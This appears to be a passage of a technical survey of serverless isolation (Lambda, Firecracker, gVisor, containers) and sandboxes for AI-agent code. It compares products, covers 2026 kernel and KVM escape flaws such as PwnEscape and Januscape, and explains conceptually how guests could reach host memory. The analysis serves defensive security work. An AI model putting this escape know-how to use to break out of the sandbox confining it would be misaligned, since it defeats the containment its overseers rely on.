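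Lambda lists the keys for an image in a *manifest* and encrypts that list with a key unique to the customer. A worker that receives a function can decrypt the list and use its keys. The worker also checks each chunk against a value in the manifest to detect damage or alteration. The shared caches handle only encrypted chunks and have no keys.

About 80% of uploads contained no new chunks, mostly because automated systems often upload the same image again. In the remaining uploads, an average of 4.3% of chunks were new. The savings are large, but damage to a popular chunk would affect every customer who uses it. AWS therefore adds an extra value when it derives the keys and changes that value from time to time and between data centers, which creates several separate copies of each popular chunk.

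A shared cache can also leak a little information in principle, since a chunk that loads quickly was probably used recently by someone else. This leak is much narrower than the one samepage merging could cause, because the chunks come from uploaded images and never contain a running program's memory.

#### Slow servers and empty caches

If 1 in 1,000 chunk fetches is slow, a program that needs 1,000 chunks to start has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of at least one slow fetch. To reduce such delays, Lambda stores each chunk in the shared cache as five pieces, any four of which are enough to rebuild it. The worker requests all five and uses the first four to arrive, so one slow or broken server causes no delay. This takes 25% more storage than a single copy, whereas keeping a second full copy would take 100% more.

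S3 normally handles at most about 0.2% of requests because the caches serve the rest, so empty caches could increase its load 500 times. S3 can handle that load, but containers would take longer to start. By Little's law, Lambda would then need more slots for the same number of requests, which would mean still more starts. To keep this cycle from getting out of control, Lambda limits how many containers can be starting at once and rejects others until some finish. AWS regularly tests whether the system can recover from an empty cache at full load.

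### Changes to Lambda in 2025 and 2026

Lambda has grown to more than 15 trillion function calls a month, according to AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*. Customers have also been using it for longer jobs. Recent changes mostly deal with the cost of a microVM that handles one request at a time.

A function often spends most of its time waiting for a database or another service. In *The biggest re:Invent 2025 serverless announcements*, Cui (2025) writes that a common reason people call Lambda expensive at large scale is that customers pay for processor time their functions don't use while waiting. Overcommitment lets AWS sell that time to another customer, but it doesn't lower the first customer's bill.

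AWS now offers four ways to run code on Lambda:

| Option | What isolates environments from each other | Requests handled at once | Maximum duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event Functions, the original service | Firecracker | One | 30 minutes |
| Web Functions | Firecracker | Several | 15 minutes for each request |
| Event Functions on Managed Instances | Containers, inside virtual machines that belong to one customer | Several | 30 minutes, or 90 for work done in the background |
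| Lambda MicroVMs | Firecracker | Up to the customer's program | 8 hours |

Web Functions, which AWS launched in October 2026, run ordinary web servers. One microVM can handle several requests at once, working on some while others wait. AWS charges for memory throughout the microVM's life but for the processor only when the code is using it. This roughly matches what an idle guest costs AWS. Lambda MicroVMs give customers direct control of the guest and are mainly for running code from users or AI systems.

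Managed Instances, introduced in November 2025, run functions in containers on servers in the customer's own account, according to AWS's *Lambda Managed Instances*. They do not use Firecracker, and their design is close to Lambda's first one. The customer pays the normal price of the servers plus a fee, and has to keep some servers running even when there are no requests. The service suits companies with heavy, steady traffic.

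Isolation between functions is weaker. AWS warns in *Security and permissions* that these containers are not a security boundary, so all functions on one group of servers must be mutually trusted. A business that runs its own users' code there would need a separate group of servers for each user it didn't trust.

Managed Instances also let Lambda offer GPUs, which Firecracker does not support. Up to 48 requests can share one copy of an AI model on each GPU, according to InfoQ's *AWS Lambda Now Runs GPU Inference with 48 Concurrent Invocations* (2026). If each request ran in its own microVM, each would need its own copy of the model, and a GPU may barely have room for one copy of a large model.

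According to AWS, Lambda's time limit rose from 60 seconds in 2014 to 5 minutes in 2015, 15 minutes in 2018 and 30 minutes in November 2026. InfoQ's *AWS Lambda Doubles Its Timeout to 30 Minutes After Eight Years* (2026) notes that the latest increase can double the number of slots a customer needs. By Little's law, requests that run twice as long occupy twice as many slots at the same request rate. For longer jobs that mostly wait, Lambda has *durable functions*, which save their progress and can then stop completely. They can last up to a year and take up no slot while waiting.

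A business that uses Lambda may serve many of its own users with one function, and normally the same microVM handles their requests one after another. In November 2025, AWS (2025) added a *tenant isolation mode*, in which the business labels each request with a user and Lambda never reuses a microVM for a different user. An attacker who takes over the guest can then read only one user's requests.

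Tenant isolation reduces density. *The biggest pre:invent serverless announcements you may have missed* warns that customers will need more slots for the same number of requests and may have trouble scaling up quickly. Suppose 100 users each send one short request a minute, at different times. One slot could serve them all, but with tenant isolation they need 100 slots, each idle nearly all the time. The article also notes that tenant isolation doesn't stop the function from reading the wrong user's records in a database.

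### Other serverless platforms

AWS's container service, Fargate, also uses Firecracker. The customer supplies a container and AWS finds a server for it. According to AWS's *Serverless and Containers*, Fargate and Lambda both run Firecracker on bare-metal servers. *What you need to know about Lambda MicroVMs* (2026) notes that Fargate restricts what a customer can do inside the microVM, although the boundary around it is the same.

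Customers who manage their own servers on AWS got a similar option in November 2026. *Nitro Sandboxes* puts a group of containers in its own Firecracker microVM when the customer changes one setting, according to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026). AWS charges nothing extra but allows at most five sandboxes per virtual CPU, so a server with 96 virtual CPUs can run at most 480, far fewer than the thousands of microVMs on a Lambda worker. On servers with hyperthreading, customers also get only half the computing power, presumably because each core runs one thread instead of two. Lambda customers don't see this loss directly because they don't pay for whole servers.

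InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* (2026) compares AWS with three other large providers that have made different choices. Azure runs its short-lived sessions in virtual machines on Microsoft's own hypervisor, Hyper-V. Google uses gVisor for sandboxes on its managed container service, and Cloudflare offers both V8 isolates and containers.

Cloudflare chose isolates because it budgets a couple of megabytes of memory for each tenant. Firecracker's 3 megabytes of overhead would exceed that even if the guest's kernel and program used no memory.

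gVisor fits between isolates and microVMs. Unlike an isolate, it runs most Linux programs, but it needs neither a guest kernel nor virtualization features in the processor. Its sandbox is an ordinary process with no fixed allocation of memory, so memory that it frees can go straight back to the host without a balloon. It also runs on almost any rented server, whereas Firecracker on AWS required a bare-metal one until February 2026.

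Even AWS Labs uses gVisor in its *agent sandbox*, a set of open-source tools for running AI-written code on AWS's container service. gVisor keeps that code away from most of the host kernel's system calls. The project lists Kata Containers with Firecracker as a future option for customers who want a boundary enforced by hardware.

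## MicroVMs, user-space kernels and containers as sandboxes for AI-written code

AWS designed Lambda for functions that answer a request and then wait for the next one. An AI agent needs something closer to a personal computer. To fix a bug, for example, a coding agent might download a project, install its dependencies, start a database, and then edit files and rerun the tests for hours. The sandbox has to keep those files and running programs throughout, even while the user is away.

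Agents often need root access, because installing system packages normally requires it. Two of the five sandbox products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested run programs as root by default. In a microVM, the program has root access only inside the guest, but this still lets it send malformed requests to the VMM.

Another useful feature is *forking*, or copying a sandbox in the middle of its work. Suppose an agent has spent ten minutes setting up a project and has three ideas for fixing a bug. The service can take a snapshot, restore three microVMs from it, and try one idea in each. Forking is also useful for training models, because a model may practice one task many times from the same starting point. The copies start with the same secrets and random state, so they need the same precautions as any other guests restored from one snapshot.

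Many people run agents on their own laptops, next to their private files and login keys. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Sandlock* that developers may not have administrator rights on these machines, and that an agent may run short commands dozens of times a minute. If each command needs a new sandbox, even a startup time of a third of a second becomes noticeable.

### Hosted and local products

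E2B rents out cloud sandboxes and runs each one in its own Firecracker microVM. In *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*, its head of engineering, Srnka (2026), lists the sandboxes' main uses as running code, controlling web browsers, training models and hosting long-running agents. Prasakis (2026) says in *SideKernel* that Vercel Sandbox, from the web hosting company Vercel, also uses Firecracker.

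Other products run microVMs on the user's own computer. The open-source project microsandbox uses libkrun and supports macOS, Linux and Windows. It needs neither root access nor a permanent background service, and it can save a sandbox's disk or resume earlier work. The same sandbox can run in the project's cloud. Docker Sandboxes, which Docker released in January 2026, is free but not open source. It comes with several popular coding agents, automatically shares the current project folder with the guest, and keeps installed packages when the sandbox restarts.

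Prasakis built SideKernel after surveying 80 people, mostly engineers, from his professional network and university. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 ran them in a sandbox and 35 had never done so, most often because they had never considered it. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, 8 complained about having to set up all their tools again, 8 about networking, and 7 about sharing files. The sample is small. A third of the coding agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects sandboxes to be even less common elsewhere.

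SideKernel is designed to make the sandbox feel like the user's own Mac. Its VMM uses Apple's virtualization software to start a small Linux kernel with an Ubuntu file system. Each session gets a new microVM, but a *save* command stores installed packages and settings for later sessions. SideKernel also copies the user's settings for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into the guest.

Prasakis then checked five products for 23 features related to the survey's complaints. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, while microsandbox and two similar products each had 12. These scores don't measure security or how pleasant the features are to use, and the developer of one of the products assigned them. SideKernel has not had a formal security review, and it cannot test native Mac applications because its guest runs Linux.

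SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes both share the project folder with the guest, which Firecracker's developers avoided doing. Sharing requires extra code on the host and exposes the folder itself, so an agent that deletes the wrong files destroys the originals, however strong the boundary around the guest is. Prasakis accepts this risk because an agent running directly on the Mac would have the same access. A user can limit the damage by keeping a copy of the project outside the folder.

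### How gVisor handles a system call

gVisor has no guest kernel. Instead, an ordinary host program named the *Sentry* does most of a kernel's work, which makes it a *user-space kernel*. It is written in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. In gVisor's usual setup, the host kernel intercepts each system call from the sandboxed program and passes it to the Sentry without carrying it out. The Sentry keeps its own records of processes and open files, and it has its own networking code. When it needs something from the host, such as data on a disk, it makes a system call of its own.

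Suppose a program opens a file named notes.txt and reads its first 4,096 bytes, which are not yet in memory:

- In a container, the host kernel handles both calls. It finds the file, checks the program's permissions, reads the drive and copies the data to the program.
- In gVisor, the Sentry handles both calls. It works out which host file the name refers to, and either the Sentry or a helper process opens that file. The Sentry then requests the data from the host kernel and passes it to the program.
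- In a microVM with a virtual disk, the guest kernel handles both calls. It works out which disk sectors hold the data and puts a request in a virtio queue. The VMM reads those 4,096 bytes from the disk image and writes them into the guest's memory.

The three designs therefore expose different host code to the program:

| | Container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What handles the program's system calls | Host kernel | Sentry | Guest kernel |
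| What interprets the file name | Host kernel | Sentry, then the host kernel | Guest kernel |
| What the host kernel has to do | Carry out the program's own calls | Open and read a file for the Sentry | Read part of a disk image for the VMM |
| What an attacker has to break to control the host kernel | The host kernel | The Sentry, then the host kernel | The VMM, then the host kernel; or KVM alone |

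gVisor's Sentry has to interpret far more kinds of request than a VMM does, because it implements a large part of Linux. But gVisor can work without KVM, and a flaw in KVM could directly give a microVM's guest control of the host kernel. These differences make it hard to rank the two designs from their structure alone.

gVisor's design also costs speed and compatibility. Andronchik and Lokhmakov repeatedly ran a Python program that loads two large libraries. The Sentry made about 13,000 host system calls for each run, while Firecracker made about 170, because the guest kernel handled most of the work itself. Programs that use io_uring get an error in gVisor, since the Sentry did not support it in these tests. Build tools can also depend on details of Linux that the Sentry reproduces imperfectly, according to Wang and Zheng.

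### Five products on one server

Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study, from May 2026, is the most detailed comparison of these designs as AI sandboxes. They tested E2B, microsandbox, gVisor, a microVM product named arrakis, and Daytona, which uses containers. All five ran on one physical server with their default settings. The authors examined six properties of each:

1. how much of the kernel a program could reach
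2. how much it could learn about the host
3. whether the operator could add further Linux protections
4. how many security flaws the public record contained
5. how quickly the product adopted fixes
6. how thoroughly its developers tested for unknown flaws

| Product | Process threads with a seccomp filter | Risky kernel features reachable, of 14 | Host details exposed, of 28 | Protections the operator cannot add, of 7 | Published flaws in two years |
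|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B (Firecracker) | 5 of 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | 32 of 33 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | 0 of 16 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gVisor | 30 of 30 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Daytona (runc) | 0 of 15 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 4 |

The last column lists flaws in the underlying software that isolates the program. For Daytona, this is runc, which Docker uses to start containers.

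#### Filters and reachable features

System-call filters limit what an attacker could do after taking over Firecracker or gVisor's Sentry. Firecracker's filter allows 55 system calls and gVisor's allows 84. These totals can be compared because Firecracker and the Sentry are both host processes. No filter was found on the corresponding process in microsandbox or Daytona.

The 14 risky features are parts of Linux, such as io_uring, that attackers have often used to gain root or escape from containers. The study ranks the products by how many of them a sandboxed program can reach. By this measure, arrakis is slightly worse than Daytona, although arrakis gives each sandbox its own kernel.

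This ranking is misleading because different kernels handle the requests. If a program in a Daytona container exploits a flaw in io_uring, it attacks the host kernel. In arrakis, the same program attacks its own guest kernel and still has to get past the VMM or KVM. In gVisor, it reaches the Sentry's version of the feature. Andronchik and Lokhmakov make this distinction when they discuss Linux flaws, but their count doesn't reflect it. They also attribute E2B's low count to Firecracker's filter, but that filter applies to the VMM, not to programs in the guest. The guest's settings are a more likely cause.

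One of arrakis's 12 features, access to KVM for programs in its guest, does matter to the host. This access means that nested virtualization was on by default, which requires the host's KVM to run extra code that a hostile guest can send requests to. An operator who doesn't need virtual machines inside the sandbox should turn nested virtualization off.

#### Host details and added protections

The leak tests looked for information that could help an attacker identify the server or choose an exploit. Daytona's containers could read the host's kernel version, processor model and disk serial numbers, among other details. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and machine model, and arrakis revealed the processor model. Firecracker and libkrun revealed nothing in these tests. Most of the container leaks occur because containers share the host's kernel, whereas an operator can fix arrakis's one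 leak by changing a setting.

Daytona does poorly on added protections mainly because it always starts its containers in Docker's *privileged* mode, which turns off Docker's normal seccomp filter and several other defenses. runc itself supports all seven protections checked. Daytona is therefore a poor representative of containers in general, and a carefully configured container would do better on several of these measures.

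For the microVM products, the paper concludes from source code and configuration that an operator could add every protection relevant to the test server. It did not test whether the products still worked with the missing protections turned on. At least one of the missing protections, which maps the process's root account to an ordinary account on the host, may prevent a VMM from using KVM.

#### Delayed updates

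The developers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc normally publish a flaw and its fix on the same day. Products built on their software can take much longer to adopt the fix. One such product, arrakis, had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for at least 471 days, during which Cloud Hypervisor had 12 releases, including fixes for two serious flaws.

E2B also publishes software for companies that want to host its sandboxes themselves. Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that the default Firecracker version in its *orchestrator*, the program that manages the sandboxes, had not changed for 399 days. That figure is probably too high, because the default was version 1.14.1 and Firecracker 1.14 came out in December 2025, less than six months before the study. But the default lacked the fix for the flaw in Firecracker's optional PCI code, which AWS had disclosed at least 44 days earlier.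 E2B does not publish which version its own cloud uses.

Daytona was more up to date than either, because its standard installation uses a recent version of Docker, which includes runc. microsandbox updated libkrun every one to three months. gVisor's developers often released fixes months before they announced the flaws, with gaps of 165 to 458 days for four of them. Anyone who installed new releases promptly was protected early, but operators of older versions had no warning that they needed to update.

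A microVM product with an outdated VMM can be exposed to known flaws that a well-maintained container product has fixed. Customers may learn more by asking a provider how quickly it installs security updates than by asking which VMM it uses.

#### Flaws nobody has found

Counts of published flaws are hard to interpret, because a project with more of them may just have had more people looking. libkrun had none, but the paper also found no public *fuzzing* of it, which is automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to look for errors. The paper therefore concluded that libkrun's record was unmeasured rather than good.

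gVisor was the only one of the five with continuous fuzzing and public results. Cloud Hypervisor had 18 fuzzing programs, but its automated checks only made sure that they compiled and didn't run them. In May 2026, its developers disclosed a serious flaw in disk code that one of these programs was meant to test. An outside security researcher had found it by hand. Firecracker's public code had no fuzzing program at all, although AWS may well run one internally.

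The comparison deliberately does not combine the six measures into one ranking, but it does set a standard for resistance to escapes. The standard requires no published escape flaws in the previous two years, plus either continuous fuzzing or a strict filter. Only gVisor met it without reservations. Firecracker fell short because of two flaws in 2026, one in the jailer and one in its optional PCI code. Because there are so few known flaws, discovering one more could reverse the result.

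The study assumes that an operator runs untrusted code on its own servers for its own purposes. It leaves out attacks by one customer on another and side channels, which can leak information without an escape from the sandbox. A laptop user may reasonably ignore both, but they are central for a company like E2B, which serves many customers. The study also did not include attempts to break out of any product.

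### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Two sets of Linux flaws in spring 2026 showed the practical value of a separate kernel. The first, Copy Fail, was in algif_aead, a module that gives ordinary programs access to the kernel's encryption functions. It let a program change the copy of a file in the kernel's page cache without permission to change the file itself. According to Ubuntu's advisory, *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Stanescu, 2026), the flaw let an ordinary user become root and might also allow escapes from containers.

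All containers on a host share its page cache, and containers built from the same image often use the same cached copy of a file. If a flaw lets one container change that copy, the change can affect the others. A microVM's guest kernel keeps its own page cache in the guest's memory, so the same flaw affects only that guest.

The fix for the Copy Fail kernel flaw came too late for many operators. Linux developers received a report on March 23 and committed a fix on April 1, according to University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026). The flaw became public on April 29, and the university noted reports of attacks the next day. Docker found that most Linux distributions had no fix ready on April 29. Ubuntu first disabled the affected module and later released corrected kernels. Docker tried to protect users by blocking access to the module, but its first attempt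 broke 32-bit programs.

Eight days after Copy Fail became public, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws with similar effects. Ubuntu's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) locates one in the modules for IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, and the other in the modules for RxRPC, a protocol for a network file system. Updated kernels fix both. Blocking algif_aead did not protect against either flaw, so operators who had dealt with Copy Fail had to act again.

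Ubuntu warned that both sets of flaws might allow escapes from containers, but nobody had published a working example when its advisories came out. Sandbox companies made stronger claims. The post *Dirty Frag* by ShivamNayak11, from a company that sells Firecracker sandboxes, describes a test of the public exploit for one of the two flaws. In a Docker container with a seccomp filter, an ordinary user became root in under two seconds and could read the host kernel's startup settings, although the post doesn't report taking control of the host. The exploit also worked in a Firecracker guest with an unpatched kernel, but the company's attempts to reach the host from there failed. This result is expected from Firecracker's design, but it is not evidence that a guest could never escape, because the exploit did not target Firecracker or KVM.

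Srnka says Copy Fail did not affect E2B because each sandbox has its own kernel, and because E2B had left the vulnerable module out of that kernel, since agents don't need it. Trimming a guest kernel can thus improve security as well as speed. The security benefit is smaller in sandboxes that already give the agent root, because an attacker there gains little from a flaw that grants root.

gVisor also offered protection. Andronchik and Lokhmakov write that programs in gVisor generally can't reach flaws like Copy Fail, because the Sentry doesn't forward the necessary requests to the host.

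Operators of microVMs still have to update the host kernel, because an attacker who took over the VMM could try to exploit a flaw in it unless the VMM's seccomp filter blocked the attempt. A separate guest kernel mainly gives them more time to patch. When such a flaw becomes public, a hostile program in a container may be one step from controlling the host, while one in a microVM still has another barrier to get past.

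### Sandboxes that share the host kernel

Sandlock accepts the risk of a shared kernel in exchange for speed and more precise control. It runs each command as an ordinary Linux process and needs no root, disk image or virtual machine. The kernel enforces the rules that are known in advance, using a seccomp filter and *Landlock*, a Linux feature that lets a process give up access to files and network ports. A separate supervisor process makes decisions that depend on what the program is doing, such as whether it may connect to a particular server.

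In Wang and Zheng's tests on a laptop-class processor, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a simple command. The whole command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock and 44 times as long in Docker. The database program Redis ran as fast in Sandlock as without it, but about 76% as fast in Docker. When the supervisor has to check network traffic, each small exchange takes about 35 microseconds longer, which is negligible next to a call to a language model.

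Suppose an agent runs 30 commands a minute, each in a new sandbox. Wang and Zheng estimate that Firecracker takes about 100 milliseconds to start, so the agent would spend about 3 seconds of every minute waiting, compared with about 0.2 seconds with Sandlock. However, an agent can run all its commands in one microVM and wait only once. The main advantage of a new sandbox for each command is that each can have different permissions. For example, a package installer may need the internet, while the tests that follow don't.

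Sandlock can also record a program's file changes without applying them, so the user can inspect them and then keep or discard them. This guards against unwanted changes, which a microVM with a shared project folder does not prevent. Sandlock can also connect commands so that one reads private files without network access and passes only its output to another, which has network access but cannot read the files.

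Sandlock's weakness is that a program exploiting a kernel flaw like Copy Fail might gain control of the developer's whole computer. Wang and Zheng explicitly exclude kernel flaws and side channels from the attacks that Sandlock is meant to stop. Its memory limits also depend on the supervisor counting certain system calls, which is less reliable against a hostile program than the kernel's own cgroups. For services with hostile tenants, Wang and Zheng write that "a microVM remains the right answer".

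An operator could combine the two approaches by running Sandlock inside a microVM, which would give each command its own permissions and still keep the host kernel out of direct reach. The guest kernel would have to be Linux 6.12 or later, which Sandlock requires. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, microsandbox and arrakis had new enough guest kernels, but E2B's was version 6.1.

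## Software flaws that let a guest reach the host

A separate guest kernel protects other tenants only if the host software beneath it works correctly. In 2026, researchers reported serious flaws in every layer of that software: the VMM, KVM, the host's network code and the jailer. Most have a *CVE number*, which identifies the flaw in a public catalog, and a severity score from 0 to 10. Organizations often score the same flaw differently because they disagree about what an attacker could do with it, or how easily.

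### Flaws in the VMM

The host relies on the VMM to check every address, length and command that a guest sends to its virtual devices. Firecracker's public record of failures is short. CVELogic's *amazon firecracker CVE Vulnerabilities* counts five flaws since AWS released the code in 2018, four of them in the VMM:

| Flaw | Part of Firecracker | Possible outcome | Fixed in versions |
|---|---|---|---|
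| CVE-2019-18960 | Vsock device | Crash of the VMM, or possibly control of it | 0.18.1 and 0.19.1 |
| CVE-2020-16843 | Network card | Loss of the guest's incoming traffic | 0.20.1 and 0.21.2 |
| CVE-2020-27174 | Serial console | Unlimited growth in the VMM's memory use | 0.21.3 and 0.22.1 |
| CVE-2026-1386 | Jailer | Overwritten files on the host | 1.13.2 and 1.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-5747 | Optional PCI support | Crash of the VMM, or possibly control of it | 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 |

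Only the vsock and PCI flaws might have let a guest take over its VMM. The vsock flaw was a *buffer overflow*, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Vulners' *Firecracker Security Vulnerabilities* gives it a score of 9.8. Firecracker's developers announced the fix on oss-sec, a mailing list about security flaws in open-source software. They noted that, on a host with the recommended setup, the jailer's restrictions would still confine an attacker who took over the VMM.

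The PCI flaw scored 8.7. To run code on the host, an attacker needed root in the guest and further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or certain snapshot configurations. AWS reported that none of its own services were affected. Other operators who could not update immediately could turn PCI off, but this made disks and networks slower.

Two potential takeovers in eight years is a good record for software that constantly handles hostile input. The record is consistent with the idea that having fewer devices leads to fewer mistakes. But without public fuzzing, it is hard to tell how many flaws remain.

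Emulating a device that guests don't need can give them a way to reach the host. QEMU's best-known escape flaw, VENOM (2015), was in its emulated floppy disk drive, a device that almost no cloud customer used and that Firecracker has never included.

Flaws in the programs that run alongside a VMM can be just as dangerous as flaws in the VMM itself. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kata-Containers/Kata-Containers package* describes a 2026 flaw in one version of Kata Containers. Kata ran the host program that serves shared folders as root, without a sandbox or a seccomp filter, so a guest's root user could become root on the host. The flaw was exploitable with both QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor, even though Cloud Hypervisor is a much smaller VMM written in Rust. Firecracker avoids this risk because it has no shared folders.

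### Flaws in KVM

If KVM makes a mistake in a guest's second-level page tables, the processor faithfully enforces the wrong table, and the jailer cannot help.

Several of the KVM escapes published in 2026 depended on nested virtualization, in which a guest runs its own virtual machines. KVM has to combine that guest's second-level page tables with its own, so the guest can give KVM much more complicated input than an ordinary guest can.

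#### Januscape

Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) was a flaw in the code that builds these combined tables. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359*, a guest could make KVM use memory that KVM had already released. University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* explains that an attacker with root in a guest could crash the host, or become root there and take over every other guest. The flaw had been in Linux since 2010 and affected Intel and AMD processors.

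Red Hat scored Januscape 7.8, while the public CVE record gave it 8.8. The scores differ only because Red Hat and the CVE record list different ratings for the attack's difficulty; their ratings for the damage are the same. A corrected kernel removes the flaw. Operators who could not yet install one could protect their hosts by turning off nested virtualization.

#### CVE-2026-99312

A second flaw, CVE-2026-99312, affected only AMD hosts with nested virtualization turned on. KVM sometimes left the processor using a second-level table in memory that the host had already freed for reuse. A guest could then control what the processor read there, and so choose which host memory it could reach.

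The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers at Terra Security could use the flaw to read about 127 gigabytes of host memory from a virtual server rented from DigitalOcean. On a shared machine, that memory can include other customers' data. The researchers tested writing to host memory only on their own server, where the guest changed 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory. An attacker who can write there can potentially take over the host.

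The Linux team that assigns CVE numbers scored the flaw 8.8. Red Hat initially scored it 5.6, assuming that an attacker could only disrupt the host. The DigitalOcean test contradicts that assumption, and DigitalOcean treated the flaw as critical. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* (2026) found that by the next day Red Hat's assessment was similar to the Linux team's, except that it rated the attack as harder to carry out.

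Terra found that many cloud providers were safe from the flaw because they had not enabled nested virtualization on AMD servers. However, according to the Linux team's record, KVM enables it by default on AMD, so an operator who has never changed the setting may be exposed.

Linux developers introduced the error in 2022 while fixing a different security flaw in nested virtualization. Their change failed to restore one pointer to the correct table, and no one noticed for almost four years. The new fix makes KVM reset this part of its records every time.

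#### Turning nested virtualization off

Two more flaws in 2026 followed the same pattern, and both required the host to offer nested virtualization to guests. In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported Zapscape, which was in the same part of KVM as Januscape and let a guest run commands as root on the host. In September, The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) described a flaw on ARM processors that could give a guest access to host kernel memory.

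Most microVMs don't need the feature, and an operator who turns it off avoids all four flaws, even in the months or years before anyone discovers them.

A sandbox company that runs microVMs on rented virtual servers can't do this, because it needs the cloud provider to offer nested virtualization. Other customers on the same physical machine may have the feature too. If one of those customers exploited a flaw in the provider's KVM, they might read the memory of the company's whole server, including every microVM on it. The company's own VMM, jailer and updates would not prevent this.

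### PwnEscape and the host's network code

PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) was a flaw in the host kernel's code for handling network packets, which has to forward packets from guests without letting their contents change anything else in the kernel. Exploiting it required neither nested virtualization nor a bug in Firecracker.

Network packets contain *checksums*, numbers calculated from their contents so that the receiver can detect damage. To save work, a guest can leave a checksum for the host to calculate. It then sends metadata with the packet, including where the host should write the result. The VMM passes the packet and this metadata to the host kernel through the TAP device.

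According to AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026), the host's IPv4 code used the metadata without checking it against the packet's header. A false position in the metadata could make the kernel write a checksum over a header it had already read and acted on. Later code that used the altered header could then read or write the wrong memory.

Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found the flaw with the help of an AI model during a Vercel contest. The contest offered up to $1 million in total for breaking out of Vercel's sandbox or getting around its network restrictions. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *PwnEscape vulnerability lets you escape KVM* that Yibelo received $50,000, the most available for one report, and that no other report was rated critical.

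#### What the researcher demonstrated

Yibelo showed that a guest could read the host's memory, crash the host and run code on it. Of the three, the memory leak has the strongest evidence, because he demonstrated it on Vercel's production sandboxes and Vercel confirmed it. Each packet could return about 32 bytes, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026).

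Thirty-two bytes is enough to hold a typical encryption key, and the guest could keep sending packets to get more. At 10,000 packets a second, for example, it would receive 320 kilobytes a second, or a gigabyte in about 52 minutes. Vercel stated that nobody in the contest showed they had read a customer's files, secrets or application data, but the leak still crossed the boundary meant to keep such data private.

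Yibelo crashed a host and gained root only on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. The crash took only two packets and would have stopped every sandbox on a production server. He at first withheld the details of how he gained root. In November, pwn.ai demonstrated the full escape from a Firecracker microVM (iTnews, *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*). There have been no reports of real attacks.

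The Linux team gave PwnEscape a score of 9.3. The flaw's record classifies the attack as local, so the attacker must already be able to run code in a guest. This is a real obstacle for an outsider attacking a company's private servers, but a sandbox service lets every customer run code in a guest.

#### Why a small VMM did not help

Vercel's sandboxes were a strong test of the microVM design. Each ran in its own Firecracker microVM on a bare-metal AWS server, and pwn.ai found no configuration errors and considered the system hardened beyond industry standards.

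None of that hardening applied to the faulty step, which was in the host kernel. Firecracker correctly passed the guest's packet to the TAP device. Rust prevents memory errors in the VMM, not in the host kernel. The seccomp filter has to let the VMM send packets, or the guest would have no network. The jailer restricts what a hijacked VMM can do, but the attacker didn't need to hijack it.

A small VMM can reduce the host kernel's exposure only by passing on fewer kinds of request or by checking them first. The kernel itself stays the same size. In principle, Firecracker could have rejected false checksum positions itself, but its developers would have had to anticipate the mistake and add code to a program they try to keep small.

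PwnEscape also weakens Agache and colleagues' argument that a VMM is fairly safe because it mostly uses popular parts of the kernel. The flaw is in IPv4 code, which is among the most widely used code in the kernel. According to the fix, the flaw comes from features that developers added in 2008 and 2010, so the oldest part predates Firecracker by ten years. Ordinary guests send correct metadata, so heavy use didn't reveal the flaw.

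For the same reason, PwnEscape affected far more hosts than the nested virtualization flaws. Cimpanu considers it more dangerous than the other escapes because it doesn't depend on an unusual configuration. AlmaLinux points out that the flaw wasn't in KVM, although some news reports said it was. Turning off an optional KVM feature would therefore not have protected operators.

#### An incomplete fix

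Michael S. Tsirkin, a developer at Red Hat, wrote the fix. The kernel now checks in five places that the checksum metadata does not point into the IPv4 header. This addresses the known flaw, but Tsirkin describes it as "a defence in depth measure" rather than the fuller check that the kernel could make when a packet first arrives from a guest. Linux does not appear to have added that fuller check since. Operators should install the fix, but it may not prevent every problem with false metadata.

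AWS does not appear to have published a response to PwnEscape, so it is unclear whether Lambda's servers were ever exposed. Like Vercel's servers, they run Linux and Firecracker, but AWS may have configured the network differently or updated the kernel before the flaw became public.

### Flaws in the jailer

The jailer runs as root while it prepares the restricted environment, so a bug in it could affect any file on the host. Unlike the other layers, it finishes its work before the guest starts, so the guest has no direct way to send it malicious input.

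In January 2026, AWS disclosed CVE-2026-1386, a flaw in Firecracker's jailer. It let anyone with a host account and permission to change the jailer's directories overwrite any file on the host, according to Lutra Security's *Arbitrary Host File Overwrite via Symlink in Firecracker Jailer* (2026). The flaw received a severity score of only 6.0. AWS reported that its services were safe because they restrict access to those directories, and it recommended the same precaution to operators who could not update.

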